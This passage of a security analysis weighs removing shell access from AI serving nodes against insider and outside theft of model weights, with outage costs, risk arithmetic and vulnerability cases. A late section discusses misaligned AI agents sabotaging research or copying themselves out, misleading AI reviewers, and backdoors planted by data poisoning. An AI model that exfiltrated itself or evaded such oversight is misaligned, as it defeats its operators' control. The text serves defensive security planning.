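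So the approach can work for very large models on ordinary commercial accelerators. The evidence that those models' weights are safe is weaker, because a developer keeps other copies for training, research and its own service, and a thief will look for the least protected copy.

### A draft standard for the highest security level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, version 0.1, which was published in March 2026. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and includes only measures that take years to prepare. They acknowledge help from security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but say this does not imply endorsement.

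The draft places a company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated zones for every system that needs direct access to protected weights, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). The enclaves run only programs the company has specifically allowed, and the draft's ban on notebooks and unsigned code applies there.

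The accelerators must also check the signature on each piece of code before running it. This may not be enough, because an attacker who controls the host could run approved operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or that engineers could fuse small operations into larger ones and verify that those do not leak data. The draft lists the feasibility of both approaches among its open questions.

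Code that has not been through full human review can still run outside the enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges. This helps researchers whose experiments can call the protected model from outside the enclave. It helps interpretability researchers less, because they need the weights and often choose each measurement after seeing the result of the previous one. Under the draft, each new piece of code for this work would have to be tested and signed before it could run.

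The draft describes a network with no publicly accessible components, so it does not cover a service with outside customers. A cap on outbound data from each enclave further limits what the network can deliver. An outage in this network delays the company's own researchers, whereas an outage in a public service stops work for everyone who depends on it.

### The case for keeping access

Automation repairs the faults that somebody foresaw. An unfamiliar fault calls for improvised diagnosis, and a shell suits that well because the engineer can base each question on the last answer. If an engine hangs only when two very long requests finish at the same moment, she might need twenty questions to find this out. With a shell, at a minute each, that takes twenty minutes. If every question needs a new signed release that takes four hours, it takes more than three days, and users may have no service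 in the meantime.

Google's practice supports this argument because it still keeps some shells, though few companies have put more effort into replacing them. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley (2022) told an industry conference that automated changes cannot cover every need, especially during an incident, and that an engineer with production access can fill the gap. Google writes that "complete access removal might not be a viable strategy" for teams that must keep their services running.

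AI hardware also fails often. Guo and Tomlinson describe daily and sometimes hourly failures at the largest sites, and Meta's figures for training Llama 3 are consistent with this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. New generations of accelerators bring new faults, and engineers have the fewest diagnostics prepared when a generation has just arrived.

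Suppose a service takes in $10 billion a year, or about $1.1 million an hour. If removing shell access adds ten hours of complete outage a year, the company loses about $11 million in revenue. If it values its weights at $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, removal is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by nearly six percentage points. A company that estimates its total risk of theft through a shell at 1% a year would lose far more than it gained, and its customers would also bear the outages.

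### Meta's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The next day, Santosh Janardhan, who ran infrastructure at the company now called Meta, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the network that links the company's data centres, and it took down all the links. A tool that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug.

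The company's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its services, then withdrew themselves automatically because they could no longer reach the data centres. Many internal repair tools depended on those name servers and failed too, as did the separate network that engineers keep for emergencies. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

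Someone who wants to keep administrative access could cite Meta's outage as evidence that security measures can prolong a disaster. Meta had the staff and the authority to fix the problem, but its own protections slowed them down. The automated check meant to make the command safe had failed, and people had to improvise.

The details of the outage weaken the case for keeping remote shells on serving nodes. Remote shells were useless that day because no network could carry them. Engineers needed local access to the network equipment, which a company can keep while it removes logins from the machines that hold weights and prompts. The outage also began with a far-reaching administrative command, the kind that Zero Touch Prod is meant to restrain. Janardhan thought better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He was defending his own company's design, but he did so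 the day after a very expensive outage, when he had good reason to regret that design.

The case is most relevant to how a company designs its emergency route, which may fail along with everything else if it depends on the same network, name servers or approval system. Czapiński and Wolafka plan for such failures. If the approval service is down, an engineer can act alone after giving a reason, and this should probably alert the security team. If the log store is unreachable, the proxy can keep its audit records locally. If the proxy itself is down, engineers can ask for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access. A company that has removed logins altogether needs an equivalent, such as a signed recovery image stored at each site.

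### Outages that removal prevents

People with administrative access also cause outages. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a site engineer who means to stop a service in an idle cluster but types the name of a busy one. To illustrate how such risks add up, they assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a major outage. On that assumption, the chance of at least one such outage is less than 1.4% for a team of 14 and more than 75% for 1,400 engineers.

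Google also estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of its outages. Its staff set criteria for the outages that the project might affect, applied them to a sample of internal outage reports, and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka say that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adoption, but they don't give either sum.

The estimate is useful but inconclusive. Its denominator is unclear, because the talk gives 13% of outages "in scope" whereas the book refers to all the outages that Google evaluated. The people who built the system made the judgement in hindsight, and "mitigated" may cover anything from slightly shortening an outage to making it trivial. The figure also leaves out any outages that lasted longer because an engineer lacked a shell. Most importantly, the system kept emergency shells, so the figure supports removing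 everyday access but does not show whether emergency access can be removed too.

The proxies also have drawbacks. Google lists maintenance, mistakes in the access policy, resistance from engineers, and the risk that the proxy becomes a single point of failure, which it reduces by running several copies.

### Diagnosis without a production shell

Most hardware faults do not need improvised diagnosis. In the 54 days of training that Meta described, engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times, and automation handled the other interruptions. A failed node usually does less damage in serving than in training, because it affects only the requests it was handling rather than a job spread across thousands of GPUs. If the control plane can move the work to a spare, engineers can investigate the node later without keeping users waiting.

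Engineers can log in to a test node to investigate a fault. Google still allows shells on test machines, including those where it qualifies new hardware and low-level software. To reproduce a fault from a serving node, engineers would load the test node with made-up weights of the same size and shape as the real ones and replay synthetic requests of the same lengths as the real requests. This should reproduce faults that depend on memory use or timing, but it may miss a fault that depends on particular values in the weights or on an unusual feature of a real prompt.

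Apple offers outside researchers a version of this. Its Virtual Research Environment lets them run, modify and debug the node's software on a Mac, with demonstration models. The ordinary programs run unchanged, but Apple adapted the startup process and kernel for a virtual machine, so the environment can't reproduce a failing chip. To reproduce that kind of failure, a company has to take the faulty machine itself out of production.

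In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that good test environments are expensive, and that people without one will test in production and bypass the controls.

The engineers can also add a diagnostic through a signed release. It might count how many requests finish together, or return the names of the functions in which a process is stuck but none of the values they handle. This takes longer than typing a command, but the next engineer with the same question gets an answer at once. Google similarly audits each use of privileged access to sensitive services, including emergency sessions, partly to find out which administrative function was missing, and then builds it. The three-day estimate for the twenty questions assumes that every question is new and every release takes four hours, and both numbers should fall as the stock of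 diagnostics grows. However, each new diagnostic lets more data leave the node, so it needs a review, which an engineer in the middle of an outage will want to skip.

The estimate of costs also changes. Ten extra hours of complete outage a year is a lot for a service whose faults mostly affect a few nodes at a time. The cost of training is probably a poor measure of the harm theft would cause, since a thief could use the model without its safeguards and other people would bear much of it. A company whose weights are nearly worthless to others, perhaps because equally good models are free to download, has less reason to accept the inconvenience of removing administrative access.

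### Emergency access that wipes the secrets first

A company can keep a shell for emergencies and make sure that nothing valuable is on the machine when the shell opens. Android phones similarly erase an owner's data before unlocking the software that controls startup.

To repair a serving node, an engineer would ask to put it into emergency mode, and a colleague would approve. The control plane would stop sending it requests. The node would discard the credentials that let it fetch weights, overwrite its ordinary and accelerator memory, and restart from a second signed image that includes a shell. Overwriting is needed because a quick reboot may leave some contents in memory. The system that releases the weights would refuse requests from that image. After the repair, the node would reinstall the production image before serving requests again. Private Cloud Compute already has one of the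 necessary parts, because each reboot makes the old contents of the data volume unreadable.

The wipe destroys evidence along with the secrets. If the engine has a hang that occurs once a month, the explanation may have been only in the memory the node just overwrote. The node can save its fixed diagnostics before the wipe, and that will sometimes be enough. The engineer can also examine failing hardware, drivers and network connections in this mode, since those faults usually survive a restart. Rare faults in the engine itself are the hardest to diagnose, and a company may have to add a new diagnostic and wait for the fault to recur.

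Google's emergency shells leave the machine's contents in place and depend on approval and on auditing afterwards. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many recording tools, and that even a complete transcript may be hard to follow. They recommend that teammates review emergency sessions, for example at a weekly meeting, because colleagues are best placed to notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource without needing it. That may be a reasonable safeguard for a machine that holds no secrets, but a review days later is too late to protect a model's weights held in memory.

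## Whether removal reduces the risk from insiders

The argument that removing administrative access protects a company from its own insiders has four steps.

1. A person with a privileged login to a serving node can take the weights or users' data without anyone's help.
2. Real insiders have abused access of this kind.
3. Removing the login closes that route and does not simply move it somewhere else.
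4. The routes that remain need more people or leave more evidence.

If insiders have rarely abused administrative access, removing it still helps, but perhaps too little to justify slower repairs. A company gains almost nothing, however, if the engineers who ship software gain the same power to take the weights that other engineers once had by logging in.

### What one login is enough for

An administrator of an ordinary serving node can, within minutes, copy whatever share of the weights the node holds. A cap on traffic leaving the cluster could make the copying take months, and confidential computing could prevent the administrator from reading the weights. But RAND (2024) introduces both confidential computing and hardware-enforced output limits only at SL4, so a company that has just reached SL3 may well have neither. A traffic cap also would not protect users' privacy, because one person's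 conversations fit in a few kilobytes.

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk and that guarding against them deserves significant effort. They disagreed much more about how feasible it is for an outside organisation to acquire an insider, for example by bribing or blackmailing an employee or by planting a job candidate. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats, though 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and presumably knew which employees had access to which systems.

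Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which it has since rewritten, named "internal employees" among the attackers it meant to stop, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts its safety analysis from an AI lab's controls, which include multi-party access to especially sensitive assets, short sessions for privileged accounts and bandwidth limits on employees' devices. The lab designed these controls to resist unsophisticated insiders and left sophisticated ones out of its threat model. This exclusion is awkward because the engineers who administer the serving nodes know better than almost anyone how the nodes work and what the monitoring records. If a company doubts it can catch such people, it has more reason to limit what they can do.

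### What real insiders have done

In July 2010, Google dismissed a site engineer who had used the access his job gave him to read the accounts of teenagers he knew. According to the news site Gawker, which broke the story that September, he had violated the privacy of at least four minors, and Google acted after someone reported him. Google replied that it limited the number of employees with such access, but that a few would always need it to run its systems properly. It has since removed shell access from most of its staff.

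The case fits the argument well because one person with ordinary operational access read private data without an accomplice. But public reports do not make clear whether he used a shell or an internal account-management tool, and removing shells would have left such a tool in place. He also read a few people's accounts, a much smaller task than copying terabytes of weights.

Linwei Ding, another Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of information about the company's AI chips and supercomputers between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal cloud account. He could open the documents as an employee, so he did not need to log in to a server to take them. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

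A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Business Today (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September 2026, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Business Today gives as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500.

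Ding's case is weak evidence about the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but design knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Two thousand pages might also take up only ten megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte set of weights. The case does show that an engineer at a company with a large security staff could keep removing confidential material for most of a year. It also suggests that the threat of prosecution is a modest deterrent, since each trade-secret count carried up to ten years and Ding received less than one year in all.

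Weights have leaked too. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, people outside the developer already had a copy of the weights, so removing administrative access from the developer's own servers would not have prevented the leak.

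An insider who wants to alter a model may not need a login either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned training data the main way to plant hidden behaviour in a model. They cite a finding by Anthropic's researchers that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor (a behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An engineer with access to the training data could attempt this without logging in to a serving node.

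No publicly known case involves an employee who logged in to a serving node and copied a frontier model's weights. Such thefts may be rare, or companies may have failed to notice or disclose them. Known insider cases do show that trusted engineers sometimes abuse their access and take whatever it lets them reach.

### How the power moves to the release pipeline

Even if a company removes every login function from its nodes and makes them run only signed images, an engineer who can write a change, sign the resulting image and ship it without anyone else's approval can still ship one that copies the weights. Every node will accept that image if its signature is valid. A valid signature shows that someone able to use the signing key approved the image, but it doesn't guarantee what the image does.

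In some ways, an insider who can release a new software image has more power than one with an administrative login. One release can reach the whole fleet, including every node that holds a share of a large model, while a login reaches one node at a time. The new image also inherits the engine's permission to fetch weights from storage.

An engineer without administrative access can still change the server through a release, but she loses speed and privacy. Her change has to exist as code or configuration before it runs. The build system and the control plane both record it, and tests and a gradual rollout usually delay it by hours. A colleague can see shell commands only as the server executes them or later, but can read a release before it runs if the company has assigned a reviewer and made the system wait for the reviewer's decision.

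The power to release consists of several powers. One person may be able to change the source code, another to alter the build system, a third to use the signing key, and a fourth to choose which image the control plane deploys. Somebody can also edit the rules, such as the list of people who may approve a release. Anyone who can change that list without a second person can bypass approval.

Configuration changes should go through the same review as code changes. One line in a settings file may determine where an engine sends its logs. If a company reviews every line of code but lets any engineer edit the settings, an insider could redirect those logs without review.

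This arrangement is hardest to maintain during outages. If an ordinary release takes four hours, engineers will want a faster route for urgent fixes. If that route skips the second approval, one engineer regains roughly the power she had with shell access. The company can instead shorten the tests and keep both approvals, since a colleague can read a ten-line fix in a few minutes.

A company could also stop changing the software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixing the software would prevent insiders from installing a malicious image, although anything harmful in the original would remain. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial service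 that often updates its inference engine could hardly work this way.

### Dividing the pipeline among several people

Companies that keep releasing software can split the work so that nobody completes it alone. They usually start with code review, in which a second engineer reads and approves each change before it enters the main copy of the source code.

Code review achieves little if an engineer can sign an image she built on her laptop from unreviewed code. The company therefore keeps the signing key in hardware that never reveals it, and lets only the build system use the key, and only to sign images it compiled from reviewed code. This makes the build system's administrators powerful. If its software compiles identically each time, the company can check on them by having a separate team compile the same source on separate machines and compare the hashes.

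Dual authorization applies at the last step, when the image goes to the nodes. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls mapped to NIST's, includes a two-person rule for changes to critical systems. The software has to enforce this rule. If it is only a policy, a hurried or dishonest engineer can ignore it.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual authorization with approval software or with cryptography that splits a secret between people. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a well-known way to split a secret. To share a key among ten custodians so that any two can use it, an organization chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at a height equal to the key. It gives each custodian a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two custodians can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their points. One point is compatible with every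 possible key, so a single custodian learns nothing about it. Real systems use arithmetic modulo a large prime number, but the reasoning is the same. The two custodians should combine their shares only inside protected hardware, because anyone who sees the assembled key can use it alone from then on.

The second person may not understand what she approves. An image contains drivers and libraries that nobody at the company wrote, and a poisoned third-party package could pass an honest review. RAND's SL3 benchmark addresses part of this problem by limiting code that touches the weights to simple forms of access and as little outside code as possible, which also gives reviewers less to read.

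### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is a detailed standard for the security level that deals with organised cybercrime and insider threats. It contains 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company can introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

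RAND's 2024 benchmark for the same level was much shorter. It included multi-party authorization and security reviews for sensitive interactions with the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security, and frequent comparison of running systems with a reference image. RAND also wanted companies to enforce their rules through code instead of relying on staff to comply, and to hire outside testers to act as insiders.

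When RAND released that earlier report, it said that all of its priority measures, including cutting the number of authorized people, were feasible within a year but that none was widely used. The new timetable is similar. Both are estimates of how long the work would take, not evidence that companies have done it.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes dual authorization for privileged commands, which means two people must approve them. Each organisation decides which actions need it, with emphasis on those involving protected models or the keys that protect them. At least one of the two approvers must come from the group with the highest clearance. The draft also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty so that the same pair does not always work together. NIST also asks organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate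 response.

The draft's rule on dual authorization does not mention software releases, so a company could arguably follow the draft's other rules, including the one on testing and signing code, while letting one person control the signature. A company that adopts the draft should add releases to its own list of actions that need two people.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also try to reduce the number of dishonest insiders. They sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background disclosure modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and give this as a reason why dual authorization is particularly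 important. They leave open whether companies would need the government's help to vet people adequately.

Screening catches some problems before an employee is hired, and monitoring may catch others later. NIST says there is compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime, so an insider threat programme may draw on personnel records as well as computer logs. It also warns that using those records could raise significant privacy concerns. Thiergart and colleagues list as an unresolved question whether it is feasible to monitor staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

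### One dishonest engineer in four set-ups

A site engineer's chances of stealing a model's weights without an accomplice depend on how the company has arranged logins and releases.

| Set-up | What she needs | Who could stop her beforehand | What she leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing shell | Her own account | Nobody | Server logs, if she cannot edit them |
| Shell with a second approver | A colleague's agreement to a session | The colleague, who knows her stated reason but not her commands | Both names and a recording |
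| No shell, sole release rights | A change that she writes, signs and ships | Nobody | The altered code and a deployment record |
| No shell, dual release approval | A colleague's agreement to a particular change | The colleague, who can read the change | The altered code, a deployment record and both names |

If the company takes away an insider's standing shell access but leaves her sole release rights, it delays her by some hours and gets better evidence. Both help if someone examines releases as they happen. If nobody does, she can still finish the theft, and the evidence only helps investigators identify her afterwards.

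An employee who can release software without anyone's approval may be a greater risk than one who needs a colleague's approval to open a shell. The colleague might ask why the employee needs the session. But sessions for repairs can be so routine that colleagues approve them without thinking. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often approvers refuse requests, which a company can measure from its own records.

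Combining no shell access with dual release approval is the safest of the four options. The colleague approves specific text that she can read in advance, and the engineer cannot change it afterwards without asking again. A malicious engineer would therefore need an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

Removing shells probably reduces casual snooping, even where one engineer can still release software alone. An engineer with a shell may have a good reason to be on the node and glance at a few conversations while she is there. Without a shell, she would have to write a change that extracts them, put it through the build system and leave it in the permanent record. Few people would do that out of curiosity. The 2010 case at Google was closer to snooping than to the theft of weights.

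### How the number of people affects the risk

A simple calculation shows how much a company can gain by giving fewer people access and requiring two of them to act together. A person is compromised if they turn dishonest, or if someone bribes them, coerces them or takes over their account. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of everyone else.

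If 200 people can each reach the weights alone, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18% (1 − 0.999^200). With ten people, it falls to about 1%.

If the ten can act only in pairs, the weights are at risk only when at least two of them are compromised in the same year. Ten people form 45 pairs, and the chance that both people in a given pair are compromised is 0.1% times 0.1%, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about 0.0045% a year, or roughly one year in 22,000.

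| Who can reach the weights | Yearly chance that enough people are compromised |
|---|---|
| Any one of 200 | 18% |
| Any two of 200 | 1.7% |
| Any one of 10 | 1% |
| Any two of 10 | 0.0045% |

Requiring any two of 200 people to act together leaves a risk of about 1.7%, which is higher than the risk of letting any one of ten people act alone. A company that requires dual authorization but lets hundreds of people approve requests therefore gets much less protection than it might expect.

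The 0.0045% estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that an honest colleague always stops a dishonest one. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 90% of malicious changes. The chance that one of the ten people is compromised is about 1% a year, and in a tenth of those cases the change gets through. That makes the risk about 0.1% a year, some 22 times the risk from two compromised people. On these numbers, a company would reduce its risk more by improving reviews than by guarding against conspiracies.

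The calculation also assumes that compromises are independent, but often they will not be. Someone who has bribed one engineer can use her to find a second. Two approvers may be close friends, answer to the same manager, or have relatives in the same country, whose government is willing to threaten them. A thief who breaks into the company's laptop management system could take over both accounts without either person doing anything wrong. If one compromise in 20 also leads to the compromise of a second approver, the yearly chance rises from 0.0045% to about 0.05%, roughly an 11-fold increase.

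Engineers call failures with a shared cause common mode failures. The SL5 draft guards against them in network equipment by placing two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one product does not defeat both. A company can do the same with people by choosing approvers from different teams, with different managers and different kinds of computer. Requiring both approvers to belong to the team that wrote the change makes common mode failures more likely.

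The 0.1% is only an assumption, and the lack of known cases gives some reason to think it is too high. If 2,000 people across the industry had been able to take a frontier model's weights alone in each of the past three years, a rate of 0.1% a year would mean that about six of them had been compromised. There is no public case of an employee taking weights in this way, though companies might not have noticed or disclosed some cases, and a compromised person does not always steal anything. Still, a rate of 0.01% would be easy to defend. The yearly chance that at least one of 200 people is compromised would then be about 2%, and the chance that at least two of ten are would be about one in two million. A small group whose members can act only in pairs would still be safer, but a company with a 2% risk has less reason to accept long outages than one with an 18% risk.

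### AI agents with operators' permissions

Some of the programs that run AI infrastructure are now AI agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and using software tools. An agent that repairs serving nodes might read error messages, guess the cause and try a fix, much as the engineer on duty does. Interactive administrative access covers programs as well as people, so a company that closes its engineers' shells but gives a shell to a repair agent has not removed that access.

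*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a lab that lets internal coding agents use selected internal systems and occasionally grants a model access to relatively sensitive resources for a task. That access can grow while the model is in use. California's SB 53 requires the lab to assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally, including the risk that they evade human oversight.

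Agents are likely to receive more permissions. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft partly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years away from building its next generation on its own. Both companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, but they also decide what their own agents may do.

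The SL5 draft calls AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company "a distinct form of insider threat". A model could do this because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or because an attacker has tampered with it. Thiergart and colleagues expect their defences against foreign states to cover much of this threat, and version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents as a threat separate from human insiders, states and terrorist organisations.

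Several safeguards that work on people do not work on AI agents. A company cannot check an agent's references or deter it with the prospect of prison. An agent may also issue commands faster than anyone can follow them. Most importantly, copies of the same model are not independent of each other. If two people each have an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both are compromised that year is one in a million. But if a model has a 0.1% chance of containing a hidden flaw, the chance that two copies both contain it is one in a thousand. Dual authorization therefore adds very little protection when one copy of a model proposes a release and another approves it. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer helps somewhat, though the two may have learned from much the same data. Thiergart and colleagues add that someone might write code to mislead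 an AI reviewer.

Anyone who can direct an agent can also use its permissions. If a junior engineer with no access to the serving nodes can ask the repair agent to run a command there, she has administrative access through the agent. A company's list of who could reach the weights therefore has to include both the agent and everyone who can give it instructions.

Agents are easier to restrict than people in other respects. A company can give an agent credentials for a single task, delete the machine it worked on afterwards and keep a complete record of its commands. It can also test the same agent on thousands of simulated outages before using it in a real one, where it may still behave differently.

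US agencies recommend some of these restrictions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (the agencies call AI "SI", for "super intelligence"). The practices concern incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that breach the operator's controls. The agencies want companies to limit each agent to the systems and tools its task requires, to use infrastructure once and discard it where possible, and to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without supervision.

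The agencies wrote this guidance for training and evaluation, but the same limits suit an agent that maintains a live service. The agent could choose among fixed commands, such as restarting an engine or taking a node out of use, and draft new diagnostics for people to review. Two people from different teams would still have to approve each release, which keeps the agent from changing the nodes' software by itself. If the agent submits a hundred changes a day, either the changes will wait for review or the reviewers will start approving them without reading them, so a company that wants to keep the protection has to limit how many changes it accepts.

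## Whether removal reduces the risk from outside attackers

Outside attackers start without an insider's permissions and have three main ways to gain power over a serving node. They can log in with stolen credentials or through a flaw in the login service. They can send the inference engine a request that exploits a flaw in it. They can also hide harmful code in software or model files that the company then installs. Removing administrative access blocks most of the login route but does much less to stop the other two. Attackers have recently been relying more on software flaws than on stolen passwords.

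### Stolen credentials

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of security breaches, using data from police forces, incident-response firms and others. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Excluding breaches that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their own access, attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13% of cases and by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31%. A year earlier the shares were 22% and 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

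The fall partly reflects a change in counting. Descope, which sells login software, points out that Verizon began to count pretexting (tricking staff with an invented story) as a separate way in, which took some cases out of the credentials category. Under the old method, credentials would have accounted for 16%. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, more often than any other method.

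The 39% figure is probably the better guide to serving nodes, because intruders seldom start there. They are more likely to break into an employee's laptop first and look for a key or password that gives access to a node. Both figures are rough guides at best, since Verizon's data come from schools, hospitals and factories as well as technology companies.

If the nodes have no login function, an attacker can't use a stolen SSH key to log in to them. The attacker needs some other permission that gives access to the weights, such as the right to create pods or release an image. If no employee can restore the login alone, an attacker who controls one employee's account can't restore it either.

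Removing administrative access probably hinders an outside attacker who has stolen an engineer's account more than it hinders a dishonest employee. The attacker would use a shell to find out what is on a machine and how it works, which the employee already knows. Without a shell, the attacker has to learn the company's code and release process well enough to write a change that a reviewer will accept. The engineer whose account was stolen may also notice a change she didn't write.

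But a thief with a stolen cloud credential may be able to read the weights from storage without going through the nodes. Descope quotes a finding that 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on a rented cloud service without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Removing shells from the nodes would do little to protect such a company.

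### Flaws in the login service

An SSH server accepts connections from people it has not yet identified, and parts of it run with full privileges. A flaw in it can therefore let in someone with no credentials, as two cases from 2024 show.

In July of that year, the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, and named it regreSSHion. Ubuntu's *What you need to know about regreSSHion* explains that an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network might run any code on it as root. OpenSSH's developers had fixed the same mistake in 2006 and later reintroduced it by accident. Qualys counted more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical OpenSSH Flaw Enables Full System Compromise*. Unit 42 (2024), Palo Alto Networks' research group, counted about 7 million, which it thought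 was probably too high.

The flaw was hard to exploit. In laboratory tests on 32-bit systems, an attack typically took six to eight hours of continuous connections, and experts expected it to be harder on the 64-bit systems that servers normally run. The day after the disclosure, Unit 42 knew of no real attacks and could not get the published attack code to work. A well-run company also keeps its nodes' SSH service off the public internet, so an attacker would first have needed access to its internal network.

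The other case was deliberate. *Backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reported hidden code in two releases of XZ, a widely used compression library. Freund, a software developer, had noticed that failed SSH logins on his test systems took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify OpenSSH so that it loads the library indirectly. The hidden code then interfered with the check of a user's key before login, which probably gave its creator a way into the server.

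Freund caught the hidden code early, when mostly pre-release versions of Linux had adopted the two releases that contained it. In his tests, the code became active only inside the SSH server, though he thought other programs might also activate it. A serving node without an SSH server might therefore have carried the compromised library without giving the attacker access.

Removal protects against outside attackers better than time limits, second approvals and recordings, which only govern people who log in properly. Someone who exploits a flaw in the login service bypasses these controls, and the service usually keeps listening for connections whether or not anyone has approved a session. Only taking the service out of the image, or keeping it switched off between sessions, puts the flaw out of the attacker's reach. The company has to do the same for the machines that run its control plane,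 since whoever takes those over can replace the software on the nodes.

### Flaws in the inference engine

A company can do without a login service, but the inference engine has to accept input from strangers to serve them. The worst flaws allow remote code execution, in which a request makes the engine run the attacker's code. Researchers have found such flaws in several widely used engines since 2025.

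In August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an information leak and a missing check could together let an attacker without an account take over the server. The attacker might then steal models, read users' data, change the model's answers or move on to other systems. Wiz reported the flaws in May, and NVIDIA released fixes nearly 12 weeks later, on the day of the disclosure. Also in August, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described another Triton flaw, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Combined with other flaws, it could let an attacker run code as root, and so have an administrator's powers without logging in.

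A flaw in vLLM, a popular open-source engine, became public in February 2026. It affected video processing and involved a memory error in a decoder that vLLM's developers had taken from another project. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs no account and can gain full control of the system. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default installation of vLLM needs no credentials, and requiring a key does not fully fix the flaw. Orca Security reported soon after the disclosure that nobody had publicly confirmed a real attack.

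The flaw in LMDeploy, another open-source engine, is of a different kind, called server-side request forgery. It lets an attacker make the server fetch something from an address the attacker cannot reach directly. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the maintainers' warning that the flaw exposed internal networks and cloud metadata services, which give a rented machine its cloud credentials. The attacker does not run any code on the server, so removing the shell does not prevent the attack.

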